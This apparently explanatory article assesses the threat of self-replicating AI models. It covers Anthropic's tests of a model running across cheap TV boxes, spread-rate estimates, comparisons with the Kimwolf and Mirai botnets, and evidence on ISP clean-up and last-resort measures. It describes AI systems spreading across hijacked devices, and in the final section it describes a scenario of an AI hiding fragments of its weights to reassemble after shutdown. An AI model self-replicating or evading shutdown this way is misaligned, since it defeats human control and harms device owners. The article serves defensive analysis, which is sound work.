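On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published tests on much weaker hardware. Its researchers split Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware. A token is a word or part of a word, and at that speed a sentence of 20 tokens would take about 51 seconds.

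In a separate test, GLM-5.2 installed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on emulated Android devices. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a server elsewhere.

Neither test showed small models copying themselves from one cheap device to the next, though news coverage such as Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* can give that impression. The 26-billion-parameter model ran on the TV boxes but didn't spread, and GLM-5.2 spread a different model rather than itself. None of the other open-weight models that Anthropic tried could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Anthropic had also removed some security steps, and it didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate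 across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out.

Speed is a serious obstacle. Anthropic estimates that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to get a new device ready to run a model if it worked at the TV boxes' pace. If one copy needs $g$ devices and takes $T$ hours to prepare each new one, the number of devices doubles every

$$t = g\,T \ln 2$$

With 15 devices per copy, the system would double in size every 31 to 65 days. Growing from 15 devices to two million would take about 17 doublings, or roughly one and a half to three years, even if nobody removed any.

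The system could grow much faster if it solved the problem once for each type of box and saved the solution as a script. Anthropic found that copies got better at the setup when earlier copies left them notes. Ordinary malware could run the saved scripts in seconds and use the model only for unfamiliar devices. Tom's Hardware describes such a hybrid, which is a more plausible threat than a model that has to work out how to break into every television.

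Limited computing power is another obstacle. Anthropic estimates that two million TV boxes could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with the combined output of only about 40 H100s. At the prices used earlier, 40 H100s cost $17,000–27,000 a week to rent. A replicator with money and a willing compute supplier would have little reason to hijack the TV boxes for their processors. It might do so if suppliers refused it, but gaming PCs would be far better targets because a single good graphics card can run a model of this size.

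### The forecast and its critics

Anthropic expects that models with up to 30 billion parameters could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, less than four weeks away, if they keep improving at their historical rate. Small weight-based replicators would follow soon after, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The forecast extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so it predicts general ability and only indirectly replication.

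Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that running a small model on cheap TVs doesn't amount to a security crisis. He called Anthropic's post an "interesting technical paper with a more than hint of vendor exaggeration." Engadget also said the post might be marketing, since Anthropic filed for its stock market listing soon afterwards. But a speed of 0.39 tokens a second is poor advertising, and Anthropic's own numbers are the best evidence for Martin's view of the hardware.

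Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, expects self-replicating models to appear but disputes how new the threat is. The Mirai malware already ran on many kinds of device, although a person had to adapt it to each new type of processor. AI could do that work and make botnets cheaper to build. Bailey doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly, because its network was emulated and each device was trivial to break into.

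He also argues that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to change its behaviour and appearance, as some worms do. That seems too strict, because the PROMPTFLUX malware was designed to change its appearance by having Gemini rewrite its source code, without retraining anything.

The disagreement about dates is smaller than the headlines suggest. Canal would have started to worry in the summer of 2027. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treats Anthropic's post as a hypothetical whose likelihood is still unknown. But small models had already done much of this on machines with a powerful GPU before Anthropic published its post. The Toronto worm's model fits on one GPU, and a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself in Palisade's experiment. It is still unclear whether small models can do this on common home hardware and against secured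 devices.

### Kimwolf

The closest real comparison is Kimwolf, a botnet without an AI model of its own that infected more than two million devices at its peak. Most were cheap Android TV boxes like those in Anthropic's test, and many were in Brazil and India. Kimwolf's operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic and rented out the victims' internet connections.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the American carrier Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 control servers of two related botnets, Kimwolf and Aisuru, but the operators kept replacing the servers. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities took action against the infrastructure of both botnets, but Kimwolf later returned.

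Kimwolf's devices stayed infected and could learn a new server's address from a blockchain record. But blocking its servers forced the operators to keep finding new ones, and each new server gave another hosting provider a chance to cut it off.

An AI botnet might recover without such servers if it had many complete copies of its model, any of which could control the botnet. Anthropic's warning that there would be no central point to shut off refers to this case. A model split across TV boxes would be more fragile. Anthropic's 15 boxes shared a fast local network, but few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a real group would have to span several households. The model would then run even more slowly, and internet providers could look for the constant traffic between the boxes.

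### What internet providers can clean up

Anthropic recommends that internet providers notify customers with infected devices and then limit their access to a short list of safe websites. Providers call this a walled garden. The customer can still read the instructions and download a fix, but the infected device can't attack anyone or contact other copies of the AI system.

The best evidence for this comes from a 2019 study of Mirai infections by Orçun Çetin and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. They studied 220 customers of a medium-sized internet provider and randomly assigned some of them to different treatments. Among customers placed in a walled garden, which restricts internet access, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. Emails alone had no measurable effect. Among customers nobody had contacted, 58–74% of infections also disappeared, probably in part because restarting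 a device removes Mirai from its memory. A replicator that saves its files to permanent storage would survive a restart.

A few large internet providers could reach a large share of the victims. In a 2010 study for the OECD, Michel van Eeten and colleagues found that the networks of just 50 providers contained about half of all infected machines worldwide. They identified infected machines by the spam those machines sent, so the distribution of infected TV boxes today may be different. If the distribution is similar, and those 50 providers matched the Mirai result while the others did nothing, 17–25% of the infections would remain after two weeks, compared with 26–42% if no provider acted.

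Governments can require internet providers to help. In December 2024 Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told all providers with more than 100,000 customers to redirect traffic from BadBox, malware preinstalled on cheap devices, to a sinkhole. This cut off up to 30,000 devices from the malware's operators. But the malware stayed on the devices, and the BSI advised owners to disconnect them from the internet.

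National clean-up programmes have a poorer record. Hadi Asghari and colleagues, also at Delft, compared how Conficker declined across countries over six years and found that national anti-botnet centres had no visible effect on the rate of decline. Conficker was a hard case because its author had abandoned it, so providers had little reason to bother customers about it. Providers would have more reason to act against an active AI worm, but they would still have to call each customer and answer complaints.

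Whether clean-up can contain a replicator depends on how it spreads. If each copy needs 15 devices to run and takes 71 to 150 hours to hijack another, the system shrinks when devices stay infected for less than 44 to 94 days on average. Most Mirai infections disappeared faster than that without any clean-up. A hybrid that installs itself in seconds could infect a provider's remaining vulnerable devices before staff had phoned the first customer, so the provider would have to block the traffic automatically and call customers afterwards.

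### Last resorts

If clean-up failed and the system threatened many lives, governments might consider measures that would harm everyone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might conceivably attempt alone: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, and releasing defensive AI. The paper considers them only for use against a globally distributed AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

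*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adds cutting off computing power and electricity. Gruetzemacher argues that governments should take such steps only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage from the response. A botnet that steals passwords would do far less damage than that. The two papers agree on much, but Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

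Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the internet, which governments could combine:

- The largest carriers could stop announcing which addresses other networks can reach through them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but many of these carriers are outside the United States and would all have to act together.
- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system could switch them off. Nine are American. Most look-ups would fail after about a day, when stored answers expire, but an AI system could keep using numerical addresses.
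- Governments could disconnect the main internet exchanges and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and companies' private links would still carry some.

Any of these would also disrupt payments, emergency services and industrial control systems. Gruetzemacher warns that supply chains could break down if the outage lasted for days. A gaming PC with its own copy of the model would keep running it without the internet, but internet providers and device makers would lose the connections they use to warn customers and send updates.

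Denying the system computing power means shutting down particular clusters or whole cloud regions. This could work against a replicator on rented GPUs, but it would severely disrupt the cloud's other customers. It fails if the system has moved to consumer devices, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. Cutting the electricity would stop those devices too, but it could endanger billions of people who depend on electricity for medical equipment, water and food.

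A nuclear explosion high above the ground creates an electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics by inducing high voltages in their wires. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough field over about 100,000 km². Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. He lists four conditions for success:

- The pulse actually destroys the equipment. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and Barnett notes that some data centres have special shielding.
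- The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
- The AI system suffers more than the people fighting it, who would lose power grids and communications.
- No other nuclear power mistakes the explosions for an attack and retaliates.

Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. Hijacked home devices make the problem worse, because the pulse would have to cover the cities where their owners live.

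Proposals for defensive AI sound more precise but are speculative. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would spread everywhere and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and a hunter that would find and delete the rogue system. Gruetzemacher expects that a hunter would need about as much freedom as the system it hunts, which creates a second system that people might lose control of. Even Welchia, a much simpler program released in 2003, overloaded many of the networks it was supposed to help with its traffic. It was a worm that removed the Blaster worm from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's fix.

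The system could return after any of these measures has stopped it from spreading. In a scenario Gruetzemacher describes, an AI system hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, together with a small program that monitors the news. When governments relax their emergency measures, the program reassembles the model. Keeping the measures in place permanently would prevent this, as would replacing the devices. Replacing two million TV boxes at $55 each would cost about $110 million, far less than shutting down the internet. The new boxes would need better security, and somebody would have to persuade two million households to give up their old ones.
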